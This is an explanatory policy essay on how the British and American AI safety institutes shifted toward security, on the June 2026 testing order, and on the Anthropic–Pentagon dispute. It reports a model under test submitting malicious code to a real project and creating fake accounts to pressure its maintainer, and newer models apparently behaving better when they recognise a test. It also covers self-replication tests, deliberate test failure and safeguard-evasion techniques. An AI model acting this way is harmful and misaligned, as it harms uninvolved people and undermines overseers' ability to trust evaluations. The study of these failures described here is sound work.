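The American institute carried out parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which listed a model's ability to evade human control through deception among the dangers. The institute was part of NIST, which also sets civilian encryption standards. Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety, and its 2024 strategy started from the principle that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". Late that year the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before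 release and published the results.

### What the new mandates left out

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The US government had left its own safety institute out of the summit. Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The timing suggests that Britain wanted to please Washington, though British security agencies had been involved since 2023. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the new focus was harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, nevertheless said the institute's work would not change.

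The United States renamed its institute in June 2025. A few days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a plan to keep the word "safety" and largely the same duties. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced a name without "safety" and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) predicted more attention to the potential of commercial AI, while FedScoop described the center's main role as "more or less the same".

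Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also gave it the new tasks of evaluating rival countries' models and resisting foreign regulation of American technology. In March 2025, WIRED had reported that NIST's new instructions to the institute's outside partners no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and instead asked them to reduce "ideological bias."

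| Subject | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | dropped | dropped, except for "ideological bias" |
| Misinformation | no longer listed, but research on AI persuasion continued | work on authenticating content dropped; foreign influence through rivals' models added |
| Loss of control | kept, mainly as research | not named in the 2025 mandate |
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | kept, now central | kept, now central |
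| Fraud and child sexual abuse | added | not named |
| Foreign models | not a stated task, but it has tested at least one | added |

Advocates who worried mainly about catastrophes lost little that they cared about. The change mostly hurt people who studied discrimination and misinformation and had expected the institutes to work on those problems too. But bias and safety overlap, since a program that misses skin cancer on dark skin is both biased and dangerous.

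The Center for AI Policy worried instead that the institutes would focus only on misuse. It compared this to checking an airplane's pilot and ignoring the airplane, because a model can fail badly in a power grid or a financial market even when nobody means any harm. It thought the institutes' name mattered much less than whether they kept studying such failures.

### Britain keeps studying alignment

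The British institute continued its safety research after it was renamed. In April 2025, two months after the change, it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI agent could copy itself to other computers without help. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside research on keeping AI systems under control. Although misinformation was no longer part of its mandate, its researchers also took part in a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

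The best evidence comes from an accident in one of the institute's tests. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with the model's cyber safeguards off and its internet access on. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

In October the UK AI Security Institute published a study, "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", in which its researchers reran the scenario with changes. In one version, they told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, to check whether it had attacked because it thought the target was part of the exercise. It attacked no less often. Yet when they asked the model about such an attack in a separate conversation, it often said that the attack would be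 harmful.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their output also described it as a test more often. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they recognize a test. An institute concerned only with criminals and foreign spies would have had little reason to investigate this, since nobody had asked the model to attack a stranger.

The incident also shows why such an institute needs outside scrutiny. The institute had connected a model without safeguards to the open internet, an ordinary laboratory safety mistake. It published an account of its failure, and Anthropic published a separate assessment that called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

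### The American center loses its voice

Congress gives the American center $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been the center's acting director.

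In its first year under the new name, the center published useful work, much of it about Chinese models. In September 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they performed worse, cost more and were less secure than American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center also measured how often the Chinese models repeated false claims favored by the Chinese government, so it still examined foreign models for political bias.

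These are real safety findings that people in any country could use. But Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates", and later evaluations also ranked Chinese models against American ones. The center judged Kimi K2 Thinking, released in late 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones. In the spring of 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Officials can learn from such a gap who is winning the race, but not whether either country's models are safe.

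The center's role in testing American models seemed to be growing. It had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

A month later, officials told the center to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials worried about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and were preparing a new testing system. They expected the center to keep testing internally.

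At least two reports came out after the pause, both on Chinese models. One assessed GLM-5.2, which its developer released in mid-June. The other was NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the center wrote with the British institute in July. Outsiders could therefore learn more from the American government about the dangers of Chinese models than about those of American ones. In August Congress began asking why the center had stopped reporting on how safely certain AI systems performed.

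At the end of September, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Department of Commerce (2026) said the new term better captured the technology's promise. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more money and influence. Either could happen, and with no published reports, outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

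Some work still reaches the public through partners. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI.

### The June 2026 order

The new testing system came from an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had shown how well an AI model could find and exploit software flaws. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), also called for a clearinghouse for these flaws, which opened in July as Gold Eagle.

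Under the order, agencies led by the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA create secret tests of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only consulted, and the order does not mention CAISI. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials thought a new group would duplicate CAISI's work.

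A developer that takes part goes through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it.
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the defenses of banks, power companies and other critical infrastructure.

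An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license for AI models.

The order requires tests for only one danger, hacking. A model that scored low on hacking could still deceive its developers or help someone make a biological virus, but the order would not count it as a covered model. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, an article on the AI Now Institute's website, made a similar complaint based on what had leaked about the detailed rules.

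Those rules, which the order calls a framework, are secret too. Officials finished them by early August and showed them only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they were still unpublished, and they had not been published by mid-October.

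Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to fail them on purpose, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking skills would help attackers. It is much harder to justify withholding from the public who qualifies as a trusted partner, or what happens to a model that scores above the threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It suggests using independent research centers that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The agencies would still make the final decision. The NSA would also still have another conflict of interest, since its own hackers could use the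 skills it would be testing.

The British institute tested Mythos 5 in July, before the framework was finished. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute, which still publishes alignment research, could lose early access to the models for which that research matters most.

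### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

The system affected a product launch before officials had finished writing the rules. On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

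OpenAI agreed to the request, though no law required it to. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that after this no company could treat a government request as optional. It adds that an administration deciding in secret could hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reported wider criticism that the government's choice of trusted companies was unfair and not transparent.

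Safety advocates had long wanted governments to be able to hold back a powerful model until someone had tested it. The twelve-day delay of GPT-5.6 showed that this was possible, even under an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone, and it did OpenAI little harm. But the government did not publish what it tested, what it found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The delay may have made the model safer, or it may only have given a few companies early access.

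### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and West, who blame talk of an AI race for riskier systems, also accuse AI companies and some safety groups of "safety revisionism". They mean that these organizations keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but replace its methods. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, contrasts the new tests with older standards such as MIL-STD-882, which the US military uses for system safety.

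Engineers who follow MIL-STD-882 start with one system in a specific use, such as a missile launcher on a ship. They list its hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident. They rate each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, from improbable to frequent. A hazard that could kill someone and will probably occur during the system's life counts as a high risk.

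The engineers then try to remove the hazard by changing the design. If they cannot, they add protective devices, then warnings, and rely on training and procedures only as a last resort. They check that the changes worked, and a named official has to accept the remaining risk. Greater risks require a more senior official.

Engineers treat software differently because they can seldom estimate how often it will fail. Instead, they ask how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has. A program that can fire a weapon by itself needs far more analysis and testing than one that only displays information.

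In a capability evaluation, testers might ask a model to break into a practice network or solve problems in a virus experiment, then compare its score with that of human experts. If the score passes a threshold, the developer promises stronger safeguards. The test measures what the model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm, not how often it will fail someone who relies on it.

Khlaaf and West think the new methods lower the required level of safety, partly because the new promises are vague. In industrial safety, a protective system at the highest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies have promised that their models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability of one.

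Companies also set the thresholds for their own products. Khlaaf and West contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave the public and its representatives to decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Anyone could dispute that number more easily than a threshold that a company can revise or the NSA keeps secret.

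Familiar terms can also mislead buyers. A "safety case" traditionally means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Some AI companies use the term for arguments about a model in general. A military officer who sees it may assume the model has met the older standard.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) makes a similar criticism on different grounds, arguing that companies' frameworks make a model "secure, not safe" because they check whether it stays within limits the developer wrote. Safety also depends on everything around the model, including its users, and on how much risk society will tolerate. Singhal cites Britain's renaming of its institute as an open admission of the change from safety to security, though the institute's later work on alignment weakens the example. The American order is a better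 example because it replaces a limit written by the developer with one written by the NSA.

### What the charge gets wrong

Khlaaf and West have good evidence that armed forces use poorly tested AI. Israel's military, for example, used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, although such models were known to be less accurate in Arabic. But this does not show that AI safety groups lowered the standard. A military at war has its own reasons to hurry, and it might have used the same tools even if capability evaluations had never existed.

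Defenders of capability evaluations can also reply that MIL-STD-882 assumes a fixed use, which a general-purpose model does not have. The same model may write poems, debug software and answer medical questions, and its developer cannot list every hazard in advance. Khlaaf and West partly agree. They write that assessing "general" safety would be intractable, and conclude that evaluators should examine each use separately. That works for a hospital or an army, which knows what it wants the model to do, but a terrorist will not submit his plans for assessment. Someone has to find out before release whether the model could help him, and only a test of its capabilities can show that.

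The paper also dismissed worries about models acting on their own as speculative. That view is hard to maintain after the July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real project that nobody had told it to attack. Still, a conventional hazard analysis might have prevented the accident if it had covered what would happen if a model without safeguards could reach the internet. The institute needed both conventional hazard analysis and work on models acting on their own.

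### A model that passes its test

Suppose testers ask a model hundreds of questions about making nerve agents, and it passes because it never gives useful help. A hospital then uses it to check 2,000 drug doses a day. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time, it makes 20 errors a day. If nurses and pharmacists catch 19 of them, one patient a day gets the wrong dose. The nerve agent test was accurate and worth doing, but it could not have predicted these dosing errors.

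An engineer using the military standard would start with the possible harm to the patient. Some wrong doses could kill, and errors would be frequent, so the risk would be high. The best solution would be to stop using the model to choose doses. The next best might be an infusion pump that blocks any dose above a fixed limit, whatever the model recommends. Telling the nurses to be careful would come last. A mediocre model with a good pump might be safer than an excellent model without one, and testing the model alone could not show this.

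Suppose an army uses the same model to translate intercepted calls and suggest targets, again with 1 percent of its translations wrong. A pharmacist can look up the correct dose, but an analyst who does not speak the language may have nothing to check the translation against. The error may then pass into other systems. Khlaaf and West describe an Israeli program that estimated how many civilians were near a target by counting active cellphones. It missed people whose phones were off and children who had none. If a wrong translation put the wrong house on the target list, a low count could then make the strike look acceptable.

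Hospitals answer to medical regulators and courts, but the armed forces that want a targeting system usually also decide whether it is reliable enough, and they can classify the evidence. A commander who hears that a model has passed its safety tests may not know that the tests were about nerve agents, not reliability in targeting.

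## Anthropic, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department

Armed forces usually decide for themselves whether an AI system is reliable enough to use. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to keep a say in that decision by restricting its models, and the Pentagon punished the company by declaring it a risk to national security. Three months later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. The department thought Anthropic had not restricted them enough and feared that foreign spies could misuse them.

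### Why Anthropic wanted the work

Researchers who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 and said they would put safety first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued in a 2024 essay that democracies should have powerful AI before authoritarian governments do. In January 2026 he argued that democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals. The next month, he wrote in a public statement of "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies".

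Anthropic acted on this view early:

- In November 2024 it joined Palantir, a data company with many military customers, and Amazon's cloud business to offer its Claude models to American intelligence and defense agencies.
- In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic announced them publicly that June.
- In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

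Anthropic loosened its rules for these customers. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court ruling on the later dispute, the Pentagon could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks a target without a person deciding.

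These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. In return for its models, it got revenue, a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and a role in classified work that few AI companies had.

Some people in the AI safety community, which had supplied Anthropic with engineers and investors, complained that the company had drifted from cautious research toward selling models to Amazon and the military. The usual reply, which the events of 2026 tested, was that the Pentagon would buy AI from someone, and that a careful supplier could at least set limits.

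### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months.

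Amodei had a different reason for each prohibition. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He worried about surveillance because the law had not kept up with the technology. For example, an agency that promised to obey the law could still buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers and use AI to combine them into profiles of millions of people.

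The Pentagon thought the law and its own commanders, not a supplier, should set the limits. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An officer under attack would have little time to wait for an answer. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation.

The Pentagon came to doubt this after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports said that Anthropic then raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the raid. Michael wrote that this made him wonder whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the end of February that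 the company did not object to this use of Claude.

On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to put the words "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

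Amodei refused on February 26, writing that some uses of AI "can undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. An hour later Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

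Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3, and the Pentagon told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. But negotiations continued, and on the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI agreed to

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had won the guarantees that Anthropic could not get. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* reports Altman as saying that OpenAI would limit autonomous killing and mass surveillance through its own controls on how people use its models, not through protections in the contract.

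In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called these protections "safety theater". OpenAI also lost a senior executive and received a protest letter from employees, and the number of people deleting its app rose by nearly 300 percent.

Amodei's criticism is only partly fair. Controls that OpenAI runs itself could be stronger than a contract clause that Anthropic had no way to enforce. But they are easier to abandon, since the Pentagon can press a company to change its controls without reopening a contract. An appeals court also later accepted that built-in restrictions made Anthropic a security risk, and OpenAI's controls could expose it to the same charge.

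The deal also weakened the argument that a careful supplier can restrain the military. Anthropic's limits lasted as long as the Pentagon tolerated them, and a competitor was ready to replace Anthropic. Still, the public quarrel led OpenAI to claim that it had limits too, which it might not have done otherwise.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on March 9. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might let someone spy on or disrupt its computer systems, but they define that danger differently:

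| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | concern in Congress in 2010 about attacks through foreign-made technology | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| How | sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
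| Court | federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | unlawful, August 27 | lawful, by 2 votes to 1, September 25 |

Under both laws the Secretary must also find that no milder measure is reasonably available.

The courts disagreed from the start. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

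The case visibly divided the national security establishment. Former secretaries of the armed services, retired senior officers and former defense secretary Leon Panetta filed briefs supporting Anthropic. So did Saif Khan, who helped design the chip controls on China, and Dean Ball, who had dismissed the military case for those controls. The only outside brief for the Pentagon in the appeals court came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

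### The California judgment

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that Anthropic's "risk level escalated" during the negotiations, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin took this as direct evidence that the company's public criticism was a main reason for the designation. In the record she saw, nobody had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

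She also found little evidence of danger. Michael had warned of "backdoors" that might let Anthropic disable Claude during a battle. But after delivery, Anthropic cannot change the model, shut it down or read the military's prompts. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. By the summer the government had largely dropped the claim about backdoors, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust the company.

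The government's conduct made that hard to believe. A few days before he called Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had threatened to force the company to provide its services because they were essential to national security. The NSA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could buy AI from anyone it liked, but wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She ruled that the Pentagon had not met the legal definition of a supply chain risk and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand.

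Hegseth's announcement had also gone far beyond the law. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under section 3252, contractors could even use it as a tool to write software for military systems. More than a hundred business customers had asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026.

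### The D.C. Circuit's decision

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), D.C. Circuit judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, upheld the section 4713 designation. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In his account, the dispute over the overseas operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

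Anthropic had answered that it could not access a model after delivery. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes the behavior of every new version, and that the military cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". He also held that a supplier can "manipulate" its product without bad intentions, and that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He rejected the free speech claim because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over the company's support for AI regulation. He thought Hegseth could reasonably cut ties with Anthropic entirely rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude.

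Katsas had a good point that a military that plans around a model has reason to worry that the next version will refuse more often. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. But the record in California showed that the Pentagon tests each version before using it. One refusal the government cited there occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nobody at the agency was known to have complained about how it did so.

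Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to give the Secretary what he wanted or risk the same designation.

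Her warning matters for every AI company, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. If that alone counts as manipulation, the Secretary could use the law against whichever company he or she chose. But the wording gives Katsas some support, because in 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law says "an adversary", and "manipulate" where it says "subvert". Because of these differences, Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law.

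The two courts disagreed more directly about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was punishing public criticism, while Katsas thought it was reacting to a refused contract term. Michael's memo mentions both, and the refusal and the publicity came within days of each other, so both views have some basis. Lin's view fits the March 4 email better. If the refused term were the whole problem, it would be odd for the Pentagon to declare the company dangerous just as the two sides were about to agree on the wording.

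### The request for a rehearing

Lin's judgment lifted Trump's ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), a Lawfare article, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements suggested that the law was meant for other threats.

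Panetta, former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Panetta's side argued that Anthropic's position helps the United States stay ahead in AI, so even the defense of the company's limits appealed partly to the national interest. On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to it. The full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

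### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. It gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. About two months later it publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expressed sympathy for cynics who thought such warnings were partly marketing.

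On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the newest versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States, so a company that serves the public online may find it hard to comply without shutting a model off for everyone.

The stated fear was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would misuse the models. Experts had warned that Mythos could greatly speed up attacks on banks and other businesses that depend on old and complicated software. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 use the same underlying model, so anyone who got past Fable's safeguards might gain some of Mythos's abilities.

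The dispute was about one technique. A company source told Reuters that Anthropic believed the government saw the technique as a way around Fable's safeguards, but that the software flaws found with it were already known and repaired. That would make the demonstration less alarming, but the technique could still be harmful because it might find flaws that nobody had repaired.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out what the company had agreed to do:

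- look for security risks in the models and deal with them
- work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity

Anthropic also added a safeguard that blocks the disputed technique. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. An emergency order against two models thus led to continuing supervision of the company's future models, even though the government's system for testing new models was officially voluntary.

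The order showed that a government could quickly pull a model from the market, but it is hard to judge whether the order was justified. The public learned of Lutnick's conditions from a letter that Reuters saw, and of the technique from an anonymous source. Isaac Harris, director of the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, saw the end of the controls as a sign that a process now existed. He also asked what the government would do about equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards, which an order to an American company cannot restrict.

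### What each department meant by safe

The Pentagon considered a model safe if it would do whatever a commander lawfully ordered. It saw a refusal as a possible malfunction, and a supplier that built refusals in as a possible saboteur. The Commerce Department saw missing or weak refusals as the danger, and considered a model safe if it would refuse foreign spies and hackers however they asked.

The two demands are compatible. The models Anthropic sold to the military already had fewer restrictions than its public ones, so it could loosen the restrictions on one version and tighten them on another. Both departments also wanted to protect the United States from its enemies and to have officials decide what an AI model may do. Neither had a reason to care about Anthropic's other two worries, that Claude might kill the wrong person or help the government watch its own citizens, because in those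 cases the danger comes from the American side.

That leaves Anthropic's two prohibitions with little protection. A company can expect the government to help it stop criminals from using its models, and sometimes to order it to do so. To limit the government's own use of them, it has only its contract, its public reputation and the courts, which have so far issued opposite rulings.

Anthropic kept cooperating with the security agencies. It had kept officials informed about Mythos throughout its lawsuits, and in October it reportedly paused its AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. On July 15, two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its order, Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, spoke at the Aspen Security Forum. Seth reported that Anthropic was urging tighter export controls on China. Chhabra said the company was closing millions of accounts a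 week that helped Chinese laboratories copy its models.
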